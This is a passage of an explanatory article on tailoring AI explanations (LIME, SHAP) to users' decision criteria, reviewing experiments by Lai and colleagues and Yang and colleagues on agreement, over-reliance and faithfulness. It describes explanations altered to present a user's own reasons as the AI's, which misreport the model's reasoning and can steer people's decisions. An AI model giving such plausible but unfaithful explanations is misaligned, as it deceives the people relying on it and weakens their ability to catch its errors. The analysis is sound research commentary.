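# Tailoring AI explanations to a person's own reasons, and why agreement with the AI is a limited goal

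## AI advice, explanations and the ways a person can respond

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about a case, and a person sees the prediction before making the decision. The usual examples are medical diagnosis, policing and investment. Many of these systems also display an explanation of which facts about the case pushed the model towards its answer. In recent years, some researchers have begun to fit that explanation to its reader. They estimate the person's *decision rationale*, meaning the features of a case that the person relies on and how much weight they give each one. Then they display a *tailored explanation*, which they have changed to suit this person (or a group of similar people) without changing the AI's prediction. Several of their experiments measure whether people then side with the AI more often.

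### One decision, step by step

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked online workers to read short profiles from 1994 census data and guess whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. One profile describes a married white man of 50 with 10 years of education, who works 40 hours a week in the private sector as an executive or manager. Participants also saw how many people in ten with each attribute earned more than $50,000. The number was 5 for executives and managers and 2 for people with his level of education. Participants therefore had some real evidence, which they could weigh differently from the model.

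The participant entered a guess and then saw the AI's prediction. Nine participants in a second experiment also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. If the guess and the prediction differed, the participant chose between them; if they matched, the software recorded the shared answer as final. The participant then learned who had been right. After 20 practice profiles, each participant judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. In the first experiment, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The researchers had lowered the AI's score by deliberately including many cases about which the model was unsure.

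Researchers still use the task. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) used it to test tailored explanations in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave an income task to people advised by several AIs at once.

### What the scores mean

The bar chart is an example of *feature attribution*, a kind of explanation that gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction one way or the other. Suppose the model gives the average person in its data a 24% chance of earning over $50,000, and gives this man 55%. An invented set of scores for him might look like this:

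| Feature | His value | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Married | +18 |
| Occupation | Executive or manager | +14 |
| Age | 50 | +6 |
| Sex | Male | +3 |
| Race | White | +1 |
| Hours per week | 40 | −1 |
| Type of employer | Private | −2 |
| Years of education | 10 | −8 |

The scores add up to +31, the difference between 24 and 55. They describe only the model. A score of +18 for marriage means that this model's output for this man is higher because the profile lists him as married, not that marrying raises anyone's pay.

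The adding-up is a property of SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed. Write $\phi_0$ for the prediction the model would give on average, knowing nothing about the case, and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$. Then for a case $x$ with $M$ features

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i .$$

Many sets of numbers would satisfy that equation, so the method needs a rule for dividing the total. The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on what the model already "knows" when the feature comes in. Take a model with only two features. With no information it gives 24%; with marriage alone, 44%; with occupation alone, 48%; with both, 60%. If marriage comes first it adds 20 points, and if it comes second it adds 12. SHAP takes the average over the possible orders, which gives marriage 16 and occupation 20,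 and those two sum to the required 36. In general

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a set of features that have already come in, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given only those. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ precede feature $i$. Eight features have 40,320 orderings, and real models often have far more than eight features, so in practice software approximates the sum.

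LIME, the older of the two methods, was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It generates many altered copies of the case, each lacking some of its features, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. A LIME score therefore estimates how the model's output changes with a feature for cases similar to this one, whereas a SHAP score estimates the feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. The two methods can give different scores for the same prediction.

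Both are also estimates. LIME depends on a sample of altered copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting process has sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Tailoring therefore changes scores that only approximate the AI's true reasons, though the original scores are at least meant to describe the model.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

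*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation captures what drove the AI's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that often only a complete description of the model would be completely faithful, so they settle for local faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match how the model behaves near the case in question. *Plausibility* is how sensible the explanation's reasons seem to the reader, so it depends on the reader as much as on the model.

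An explanation can be faithful to how a model works without seeming plausible to a person. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out posts right, which looks like a good reason to trust it. But the LIME scores for one post picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. People wouldn't accept these words as reasons for thinking a post is about atheism. The explanation is useful because its implausibility exposes a classifier that would likely fail on posts from elsewhere. A list of theological terms would have sounded better but hidden the fault.

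A reader of the income table might believe that occupation determines income and marriage is irrelevant. A designer who wants a more agreeable explanation could delete the marriage row. The remaining numbers would still be accurate, but the largest influence on the prediction would be missing. The designer could instead move points from marriage to occupation, so that occupation shows +25 and marriage +7. The total and the prediction would stay the same, but those two numbers would be false. The reader couldn't detect either edit from the screen alone. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that "understandability does not mean faithfulness."

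### Four outcomes and two rates

Where there are only two possible answers, the person's final decision and the AI's prediction can combine in four ways.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person agrees with the AI | Correct decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| The person disagrees with the AI | Wrong decision (under-reliance) | Correct decision |

*Over-reliance* is agreeing with the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is disagreeing with it when it is right. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow a mistaken model than the prediction alone did. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) seem to have under-relied on the AI. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy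 rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so if it did roughly as well on these cases, participants were rejecting a lot of good advice. Seeing the explanation then made no significant difference to their accuracy (p = .960).

Experiments usually summarize these responses with one of two figures. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's prediction (some papers call this reliance). The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's prediction. Suppose a participant judges 100 profiles. The first guess matches the AI's prediction on 70 of them, and the participant switches to the AI's prediction on 12 of the other 30. The switch rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The agreement rate is 82%, but in 70 of those 82 agreements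 the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

For this reason Zhang and colleagues regard the switch rate as the stricter measure of trust, and the two measures gave different results in their own data. They compared participants who saw only the prediction with others who also saw either the model's confidence or the bar chart of feature scores. The type of information had a significant effect on the switch rate (p = .028) but not on the agreement rate (p = .537). Showing confidence raised the switch rate, while the bar chart had no detectable effect. Each group had only nine people, so the null result for the bar chart is weak evidence that explanations don't affect switching. But the agreement rate is diluted whatever the sample size, because it includes cases where the person already agreed with the model, and an explanation can't raise agreement in those cases.

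(The label "over-reliance" has a similar weakness. A person who guesses wrong, sees the AI make the same mistake and keeps the guess will count as over-relying, although the AI at most confirmed an error that was already there. In Zhang and colleagues' task this can't have been rare, since the cases that were hard for the model were hard for people as well.)

Neither rate contains any information about who was right. A participant could reach 100% agreement with an excellent model or with a terrible one.

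### How acceptance and tailoring became goals

Researchers measure agreement partly for historical reasons. Expert systems, the AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, applied rules that their builders had drawn from human specialists. The builders of the medical system MYCIN found it intuitively obvious that explanations would encourage physicians to accept such a program. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) noted little empirical evidence for this belief and tested it. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated system that performed auditing tasks. The system could explain its output with a trace of its reasoning steps, a justification giving the grounds for a conclusion, or an account of its overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their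 attitudes most.

Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences, and can't readily be verified. Acceptance is a natural thing to measure in such a field because accuracy is out of reach. But for the same reason, an auditor there would be least likely to find out that they had accepted bad advice.

Interest in tailoring explanations comes from a separate body of research, on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed this research and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. On his account, everyday explanations are *selected*, meaning that people mention only one or two causes of an event that may have countless causes. They are also *social*, because explainers choose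 what to mention based on what they think the listener believes. Miller draws heavily on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who divides explaining into two sets of processes. Information processes assemble the possible reasons. Impression management governs the social exchange, in which the explainer may be trying to pass on knowledge, win trust, or make someone look irrational.

Lai and colleagues thought this explained what was wrong with methods like LIME and SHAP, which gather the model's reasons but do almost nothing to communicate them. Their remedy was to show people mainly the reasons those people would consider relevant.

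It's less clear that findings in social science support this remedy. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants had to explain why a man named George had assaulted someone in a school fight. Some believed that their listener already knew about George, others that the listener already knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener did not know. They were tailoring the explanation to the listener, but by adding unfamiliar information, whereas an explanation that features the person's own criteria emphasizes what is already familiar to them. Miller also reports a study of song recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people least liked explanations that were accurate but left out some of the causes, which is roughly what selection produces. Lai and colleagues list both finding common ground and providing new knowledge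 among the purposes of selection, but a system that serves one purpose may do little for the other.

Zhang and colleagues also observe that human explainers rarely try to help the listener catch the explainer's own mistakes, which is the help a person needs when deciding whether to follow an AI. They cite an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 87% of the time, against 51% for people alone. Explanations made participants more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy still rose because the model was much more accurate than they were. If the model had been less accurate than its users, the same rise in acceptance would have made their decisions worse.

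Does tailoring an explanation to a person's decision rationale raise their agreement with the AI? If it does, is agreement a good goal?

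## Showing people the reasons they would count as relevant

In 2023 Lai and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged film reviews with the help of an AI. Some participants saw explanations tailored to show reasons they already accepted. Neither experiment found that this made the AI significantly more persuasive. In the more successful one, tailoring made people agree with the AI less often, and their decisions improved.

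### Learning what a reader counts as relevant

Participants judged whether a review was positive or negative. The best classifiers of the time got almost 95% of such reviews right, so the researchers deliberately made theirs less accurate to give people some mistakes to catch. They trained a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, on only 200 reviews from the film site IMDb, and it got 85.2% of a test set right. LIME then picked the ten words with the highest importance scores in each review. Words that pushed the prediction towards "positive" appeared in blue and those that pushed it towards "negative" in red, with darker shades for stronger pushes.

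Many of the words LIME highlights mean nothing to a human reader. In one review the ten highlighted words included "annoying", "fun" and "cheesy", but also "was", "movie" and "watch". Lai and colleagues wanted to keep words like "annoying" prominent and make words like "was" less prominent in reviews that the reader had never commented on.

In the first experiment, participants who would see tailored explanations first gave input on ten reviews. An algorithm chose reviews whose important words appear in many others, so that each answer would apply to as many later cases as possible. One group gave *open-ended* input by reading each review and writing down the words they considered important for judging it. Another group gave *critiques* by looking at the words the AI had highlighted and marking whether they agreed that each one should count. Open-ended input takes more effort, but in principle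 it can add words that LIME missed.

Ten reviews give only about 100 labels per person, far too few to cover the vocabulary of film reviews. The researchers therefore trained a small model for each of these participants to guess the rest. It starts from a word's *embedding*, a list of 100 numbers that an existing program had computed from large amounts of text, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Logistic regression turns those numbers into a probability that the participant would call the word relevant:

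$$P(\text{relevant} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}_w)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, and training adjusts $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$ to fit the participant's own labels. If a person marked "excellent" and "superb" as relevant, the model will probably classify "wonderful" as relevant too, even if the person never labelled it. In new reviews, the software greys out any highlighted word that the model predicts this person would call irrelevant. The AI's prediction and the LIME scores stay the same.

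To train such a model, the researchers also needed examples of irrelevant words. Open-ended input contains none, and those in critiques were unreliable because people tended to reject any word that contradicted the review's overall verdict, such as "good" in a negative review, even when the AI had coloured it correctly. So for both groups, the researchers used randomly chosen words that the participant had not selected.

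The result only roughly captures a person's reasons for a decision. It shows which features the person relies on but not how much weight each one gets. Lai and colleagues preferred to ask for simple judgments because people's reasons are often qualitative. The result also treats a word the same way in every review, whatever the context. "Not" and "no" were among the top ten greyed-out words in both groups, although either can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

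### Surprising reasons and changeable ones

Relevance is one of three goals that Lai and colleagues propose for selecting reasons. *Relevance* prioritizes what the reader would consider important for the task, *abnormality* prioritizes what the reader would find surprising, and *changeability* prioritizes what the reader could do something about. All three have some basis in how people explain things to each other. For example, someone explaining a fatal car accident is more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than the car's speed of 75 mph on a highway.

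The features an explanation should show depend on who is reading it and why. A loan officer assessing an application may want the features that loan officers generally consider important. The rejected applicant is helped more by features they can change, since it's easier to make fewer credit inquiries than to earn a much higher income. An engineer looking for faults needs the abnormal features. In the newsgroup classifier that had learned to associate "Posting" with atheism, a relevance filter would have greyed out the word that exposed the problem.

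For a person making a decision, relevance and abnormality can conflict. An AI may be more accurate than its user because it picks up on a feature the user overlooks. Selecting for relevance plays that feature down, since by assumption the user doesn't think it matters. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite policy. An artificial agent would remember its past interactions with a user and use them to estimate which parts of its knowledge are probably new to that person.

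Other researchers have tested selection by asking people what they prefer. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) used language models to explain students' predicted success or failure in online courses, prompting them to select reasons by criteria including relevance, abnormality and controllability. Its 114 participants compared these explanations with standard ones. The researchers then simulated how a student's predicted result would change if the student followed the advice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) dealt with changeability. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to a case that would have led the AI to a different answer, and there are usually several possible explanations. After a study with 43 participants, the researchers could predict with 84.37% accuracy which one a user would prefer. This is good evidence that people differ predictably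 in which changes they would accept. But preferences and simulations don't establish that anyone went on to decide or act better.

### Greying a word out or hiding it

A designer could remove the highlight from any word they decide is irrelevant to the reader. This gives the cleanest display, but Lai and colleagues point out that it makes the explanation less faithful, because the reader loses information about how the model works. They greyed the words out instead, so that participants could still see which words had influenced the model. Where faithfulness is critical, they suggest leaving the original explanation intact and adding an extra mark to the words that fit the reader's criteria.

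Suppose, for example, that the AI wrongly calls a film review negative. LIME has highlighted six words in red and four in blue, and three of the red words are "this", "to" and "was". If the designer hides those three, the reader sees four blue words and three red ones under a negative prediction and can't tell why the AI made it. If the designer greys them out instead, the reader can see that the prediction relied on three words that have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film, which is a specific reason to doubt the AI.

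Words that seem irrelevant can also be good evidence. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words chosen because a sentiment classifier used them in unintuitive ways. Without help, participants judged correctly whether a word indicated positive or negative sentiment only 50% of the time. They got this right and also recognised that the model should treat the word as strong evidence only 25% of the time. Both figures are no better than guessing, though people would do better on ordinary vocabulary. A relevance filter that learned from these participants would play down good evidence along with the noise. Most of the explanatory tools the researchers tried improved people's judgments of such words, so explaining an odd reason may be better than suppressing it.

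According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), even explanation methods that score well on technical measures often fail to pick out the words that people mark as evidence. The paper also argues that human markings can't establish what a model relied on. That requires a controlled test, such as planting a known shortcut in the training data, checking that the model uses it, and seeing whether the explanation method finds it.

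### Personal input and no better decisions

In Study 1, Lai and colleagues divided 118 people into three groups of about 40. A control group saw the original LIME highlights, a second group saw highlights tailored to their own open-ended input, and a third saw highlights tailored to their own critiques. Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 50%.

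Tailoring had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09), agreement rate (p = 0.06) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). Any trend was in the wrong direction, as the open-ended group had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance.

Participants nonetheless liked the tailored version. Compared with the control group, both groups that had given input rated the AI as more helpful, said it made the task easier, and felt more confident using it to choose films. They also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because they had done more of it. Both groups rated their understanding of the AI higher too, clearly in the critique group and marginally in the open-ended group.

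The rating of understanding comes from a single survey item, and nobody tested whether participants understood as much as they reported. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people often think they understand an AI better than they do. Its experiment used *forward simulation*, in which participants predict what the model will output. Without a test like that, Study 1 is evidence only that people felt better informed, perhaps partly because they had helped shape the explanations.

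Lai and colleagues looked into why decisions hadn't improved and found two problems. One was that all participants read the same fixed set of 20 reviews, and their mistakes were heavily concentrated in two of them. Tailoring reduced errors on those two and increased them on others, so the overall result depended greatly on which reviews were in the set. Recruiting more people wouldn't have helped, since they would have read the same reviews. The researchers had fixed the set to reduce random variation, but this left them with a result they didn't think would generalize.

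The other problem was that people in the open-ended group gave little input. They named an average of 11.1 different words, while people in the critique group endorsed 51.9. The ten most common open-ended words were all favourable ("masterpiece", "amazing", "enjoyable" and so on), so the models had little to go on for negative reviews. The models weren't reliable on positive words either, and "best" and "like" were among the words they most often greyed out.

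In one example, a reviewer praises the young singer Deanna Durbin in a short film, but the AI misread the review as negative. A participant in the open-ended group still saw words like "this" and "to" in the colour for negative, while those words had turned grey for a participant in the critique group. Lai and colleagues found that people in the open-ended group were more likely to make the same mistake as the AI. Limited input can't fully explain why the open-ended group's accuracy didn't improve significantly, though, because the critique group gave plenty of input and showed no significant gain either.

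### Pooled input and less agreement

For Study 2 the researchers recruited 161 new people and asked none of them for input. Instead, they took the majority verdict on each word from the Study 1 critiques and trained one relevance model for everybody. Two groups judged randomly sampled reviews, one with the original highlights and one with the tailored version. Two more groups did the same with the fixed set from Study 1. The AI was again wrong on half the reviews.

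On the random samples, the results were as follows.

| | Original highlights | Tailored highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement rate | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance (agreement when the AI was wrong) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer, AI wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer, AI right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

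The differences in accuracy, agreement and over-reliance were all statistically significant (p < 0.05). People rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions, while their agreement with its correct ones hardly changed. Overall agreement fell by 5.7 points, so an experimenter who measured only agreement might have concluded that the method had failed.

On the fixed set, accuracy, agreement and over-reliance did not change significantly, and the trend was slightly negative, as in Study 1. Because a new group of participants had produced much the same pattern, Lai and colleagues concluded that the fixed set was biased. That inference is reasonable, but it means the whole case for better decisions depends on one comparison between two groups of about 40 people, in a task where the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time.

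Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the highlights. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words supporting the true answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. A word like "this" scores highly only because of a chance pattern in the model's small training set, and such words contribute much of the support for the model's wrong answers. Greying them out therefore removes more of the support for wrong answers than for right ones. The remaining colours are a better guide to the truth, even though the relevance model had no information about which predictions were wrong.

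This can't be the whole explanation. Even after tailoring, most of the coloured words (56.5% on average) supported the AI's wrong answer, so a participant who only counted colours would usually have accepted it. In Study 1, the share of words supporting the true answer also rose for the reviews the AI got wrong, but over-reliance didn't fall. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the reviews and keywords may matter more than the pattern of highlights.

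They offer a second idea, drawn from a theoretical paper by Chen and colleagues. An explanation can show only how the model decides, so to notice a mistake, a person has to compare that with their own sense of what *should* decide the matter. A greyed-out word makes the comparison visible. If this is right, hiding the words would remove much of the benefit, whereas it would work just as well if the benefit comes only from removing misleading colours. A third group, for whom the software hid the words entirely, could have distinguished between the two ideas, but Study 2 had no such group.

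The successful version was also tailored to a group rather than an individual. Everyone who read a given review saw the same greyed-out words. About 40 people voted on whether words such as "was" or "annoying" indicate an opinion of a film, and the majority view on that is close to common knowledge about the language. The gain may have come more from that knowledge than from any fit with the reader. Lai and colleagues attribute the benefit to their participants' reasonable intuitions about film reviews, and doubt that it would appear where the people giving input know little about the task. For such cases they suggest asking experts, whose criteria might differ greatly from the reader's.

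Personal input might have worked as well or better on random samples, but no group tried it. With the pooled version, participants again felt that they understood the AI better, but unlike with the personal version, they didn't rate it as more useful. Lai and colleagues infer that the higher usefulness ratings in Study 1 came from giving input and having some control over the AI. The extra mental demand disappeared along with the input phase.

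### How later researchers used the result

Li and Yin (2024) trained models to predict how people respond to explanations. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, they cite the two studies by Lai and colleagues as showing that explanations aligned with people's own rationales "can increase agreement between human decisions and the AI model's predictions." The published figures don't support that. Neither study found a significant increase in agreement, and the one significant change was a decrease. The closest support is a trend towards more over-reliance in the open-ended group of Study 1, but it was not significant, and Lai and colleagues warned against relying on it.

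*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites the same work as a strategy for dealing with over-reliance, which is much closer to Study 2's result. The two citations would lead a reader to expect opposite effects from tailoring. Some kinds of tailored explanation may well raise agreement, but the evidence has to come from other experiments.

Study 2 doesn't seem to have been directly replicated, and its AI was weak even by 2023 standards. Researchers have taken up parts of the idea, and *Editable XAI* (2026) gives people more control by letting them edit the explanation itself. Participants who could edit did significantly better than those with a read-only version on a measure that the researchers treat as a sign of understanding (p < .0001). This fits the benefits that Lai and colleagues attributed to giving input, and it is stronger evidence on understanding than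 a single self-rating. It doesn't show whether a filter built from other people's input would improve decisions on a different task.

Yang and colleagues ran the closest later test of tailoring in a 2026 study of how an explanation's degree of alignment with a person's decision criteria affects decisions across tasks. They warn that aligned explanations can steer people, especially when inaccurate but plausible. Lai and colleagues' method was limited in how far it could do this, because it could make a reason less prominent but never gave a word a score that LIME had not assigned.

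## Blending the AI's criteria with the person's own

Yang and colleagues removed that limit in a study they presented in 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Their software mixed the AI's weights with the weights each participant seemed to use, so it could present a reason the participant cared about as the AI's main reason, even if the AI had hardly used it. The study is probably the most direct test of tailoring so far, because they set the amount of tailoring themselves, in five steps, and changed nothing else about the advice.

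### Estimating weights from a person's answers

Participants first judged cases without any AI. From these answers the researchers estimated each person's decision rationale, which they call "decision criteria". The general idea is to train a model on the person's answers instead of the correct ones. Suppose someone looks at a few dozen income profiles and answers "over $50,000" for nearly every manager and for almost nobody who left school early, whether or not the people are married. A model trained to reproduce those answers will have large weights on occupation and education and a small one on marriage. Logistic regression, the method behind Lai and colleagues' relevance models, could also be used here, with its coefficients as the person's weights.

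Baba's (2026) tutorial on AI that supports human decisions, *人間中心の意思決定支援AI*, reproduces a screen from an earlier income study by Yang and others. One column shows the participant's criteria "as estimated from your answers using AI". Blue marks the facts that lead this participant to predict a high income, and red marks those that lead them to predict a low one. The 2026 study may have used a different estimator, but it needed the same kind of output.

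Working from behaviour has an advantage over asking because a fitted model estimates the weight of each feature, which Lai and colleagues' relevance labels did not provide. But features often occur together. Managers tend to have more education than other workers, so a participant who answers "over $50,000" for educated managers could be going by the job, the education or both. A small number of answers may not show which, and the conference slides don't give the number of cases in this first phase. If the estimates were poor, even the most heavily tailored explanations would have matched their readers only loosely, and the experiment would have understated the effect of a good match.

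People might also reject the weights estimated for them. A participant who seldom predicts a high income for women could sincerely deny that sex influenced their predictions. An explanation that matched this participant's behaviour would rank sex among the most important factors, and the participant might find it strange or offensive. This method finds "the person's own reasons" in the sense of reasons that fit their answers, which may not be the reasons they would defend.

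### The blend, worked through

Slides for a Japanese study group, posted by mei28 (2026) as *利用者の判断基準に合わせた説明は人の意思決定を誘導するか*, contain the formula:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{aligned}}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{AI}}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1\}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_{\text{AI}}$ lists the AI's weights, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}$ lists the person's estimated weights, and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{aligned}}$ is the list the participant sees. The participant sees the original explanation at α = 0 and their own estimated weights, presented as the AI's, at α = 1.

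A hypothetical model with three features shows the effect. The AI's weights and the person's weights each add up to 100. The AI relies mostly on marriage, while the person relies mostly on occupation.

| α | Marriage | Occupation | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the AI's weights) | 60 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 46 | 30 |
| 1 (the person's weights) | 12 | 52 | 36 |

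For the married manager with 10 years of education in the income task, marriage and the manager's job point to a high income, and the education points to a low one. The AI adds the weights of the facts that point to a high income and subtracts the rest: 60 + 28 − 12 = 76. The total is above zero, so the AI predicts that he earned over $50,000. The sum doesn't include α, so the prediction is the same in every row.

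The stated reasons do change as α increases. At α = 0, the participant reads that marriage mattered most. At 0.5, occupation ranks above marriage, and at 0.75 marriage ranks last, although it is still the AI's main reason. The weights change in even steps but the ranking changes abruptly, so a participant who looks only at the longest bar would see marriage at 0 and 0.25 and a different reason at 0.5.

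The bottom rows are wrong about the AI, although all five rows are plausible. Managers do earn more than most people, and someone who goes by occupation will probably find the bottom rows more sensible than the top one. But anyone who uses them to predict what the AI will do can be misled. For an unmarried man with the same job and education, the AI's real weights add up to −60 + 28 − 12 = −44, so the AI predicts a low income. The weights in the last row add up to −12 + 52 − 36 = 4, so a reader would expect a high one. The last row contains no information about the AI, and the participant would see the same weights even if the developers replaced the model with a coin toss.

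The method gives odd results when the person and the AI disagree because they weigh the evidence differently. If the married man had a clerical job, which points to a low income, the AI's total would be 60 − 28 − 12 = 20, so it would still predict over $50,000. The person's total would be 12 − 52 − 36 = −76. A blend's total would be 20 − 96α, which falls below zero once α passes about 0.21. From α = 0.25 upwards, the displayed weights would therefore support the person's first guess and contradict the prediction they are meant to explain.

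A participant could see the conflict if the display used bars that point left or right, but not if it showed only how important each feature was. In that case, the participant would learn only that the AI had used the right features. Yang and colleagues describe their adjustment as changing which criteria the explanation highlights, which sounds more like a display of importance, though the slides don't make this clear.

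This problem doesn't arise when a person disagrees with the AI because they applied their own criteria unevenly. A participant might hastily guess "under $50,000" for the married manager, whose total by the participant's own weights is 12 + 52 − 36 = 28. The tailored explanation then makes a consistent case for the AI's answer in terms the participant already accepts. It may even correct the participant's mistake, although it still misreports the AI's reasoning.

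### Fifty cases and an undisclosed adjustment

The experiment ran online with 167 participants. In the main phase, each person judged 50 cases, ten at each value of α, which the researchers assigned at random. For each case, participants made an initial decision, looked at the AI's prediction and explanation, and then made a final decision. Yang and colleagues never altered a prediction, and they did not tell participants about the adjustment until this phase was over. They measured the agreement rate and collected ratings of trust, satisfaction, understandability and other qualities on five-point scales. They compared each result with the result at α = 0.

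There were three tasks:

- Income, the same $50,000 question that Zhang and colleagues had used. The researchers call this task objective.
- Reoffending, in which they predicted whether a defendant would commit another offence within two years. This is the high-stakes task.
- Dating, in which they predicted whether someone would like to date again. The researchers call this one subjective, because personal preference drives it so heavily.

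Participants gave their first answers before they saw the explanation, so α can't have influenced those answers. Random assignment also spreads the easy and hard cases over the five levels of α. A difference in agreement between α = 0 and α = 0.75 should therefore come from what people did after reading the explanation.

The agreement rate still understates that difference. Suppose a participant's first answers match the AI's in seven cases out of ten, and the participant never abandons a matching answer. A 5-point rise in the agreement rate then means a rise of almost 17 points in the switch rate.

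### Agreement rose in two tasks out of three

In the income task, agreement rose significantly once α reached 0.75. The same was true in the dating task, but agreement was already higher at 0.25, where the AI's weights still make up three quarters of the explanation. Yang and colleagues take the increase at 0.25 as evidence that a minimal adjustment can steer people in a matter of preference. The slides label only the increases at 0.75 and above as significant, so the one at 0.25 deserves less confidence. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly at any level.

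So tailoring can raise agreement, which the film-review experiments had failed to show. Greying out a reason the reader would reject draws attention to the mismatch between the AI and the reader, while blending shrinks the mismatch and, at α = 1, removes it. The experiments also used different tasks and AIs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that knowing an explanation is tailored isn't enough to predict what people will do.

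The slides and the abstract don't give effect sizes, the accuracy of the AI or the participants, or how the researchers divided 167 people among three tasks. A significant increase in agreement could be 2 points or 20. The income task has right answers, but without accuracy figures we can't tell whether the extra agreement came from people correcting mistakes or making new ones. The explanations give little reason to expect agreement to rise mainly when the AI is right. At α = 1 the weights carry no information about the AI, so they can help people tell its good predictions from its bad ones only by reminding them of criteria they already had.

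*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers some support of a different kind. Participants chose between AI advisors that recommended either the decision the participant's values favoured or the opposite, and that either did or did not argue from those values. When participants asked for advice, they preferred an advisor who shared their reasons but not their decision. When the advisors recommended the decision a participant's values favoured, whether the reasons also matched made no detectable difference.

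This fits the blending experiment, in which a matching reason can raise agreement only where the participant first disagreed. It also suggests that people want such an advisor to make a serious argument for the other side, starting from what they care about, which is a respectable thing to want. However, people may choose an advisor without following its advice. And an advisor who argues from your values gives you an argument you can assess, whereas a blended explanation misrepresents how the AI reached its answer.

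### Stable decisions and rising trust

In the reoffending task, decisions did not change, but ratings of trust and satisfaction rose significantly, most notably at α = 0.75 and above. Yang and colleagues say the decisions remained cautious, presumably because a wrong prediction about a defendant could do serious harm. This is consistent with an earlier study by the same researchers, *Does Context Affect the Rationales for Human Awareness?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2024), which examined how people judge without AI, including the role of the outcome's importance and the decision's content. The researchers concluded that the explanation people need before they trust an AI varies with the setting.

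Caution is a reasonable guess, but the three tasks differ in much more than their stakes, including the people and facts involved. Perhaps participants' first answers in the reoffending task matched the AI's more often, leaving less room for agreement to rise. The stakes in this online experiment were also imaginary, since nobody's freedom depended on the answers. A cleaner test would keep the same defendants and the same AI and vary only what participants believed would result from their answers. Without such a test, the null result is weak evidence that judges or parole officers would resist a tailored explanation.

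The slides also describe a risk of "unconscious over-reliance" in this task. The data don't establish this, since agreement with the AI hadn't detectably changed. The ratings are still concerning, because participants trusted the AI more when α was higher, and a higher α makes the explanation less faithful unless the person's weights equal the AI's. Someone who used such a system every day for a year might begin to check its advice less carefully, but fifty cases are too few to test this.

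Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that alignment raised the subjective measures in this task "without improving decisions". This wording could mislead readers, because the slides for the same task report only that agreement stayed level, not whether accuracy changed.

### More alike in how far they follow

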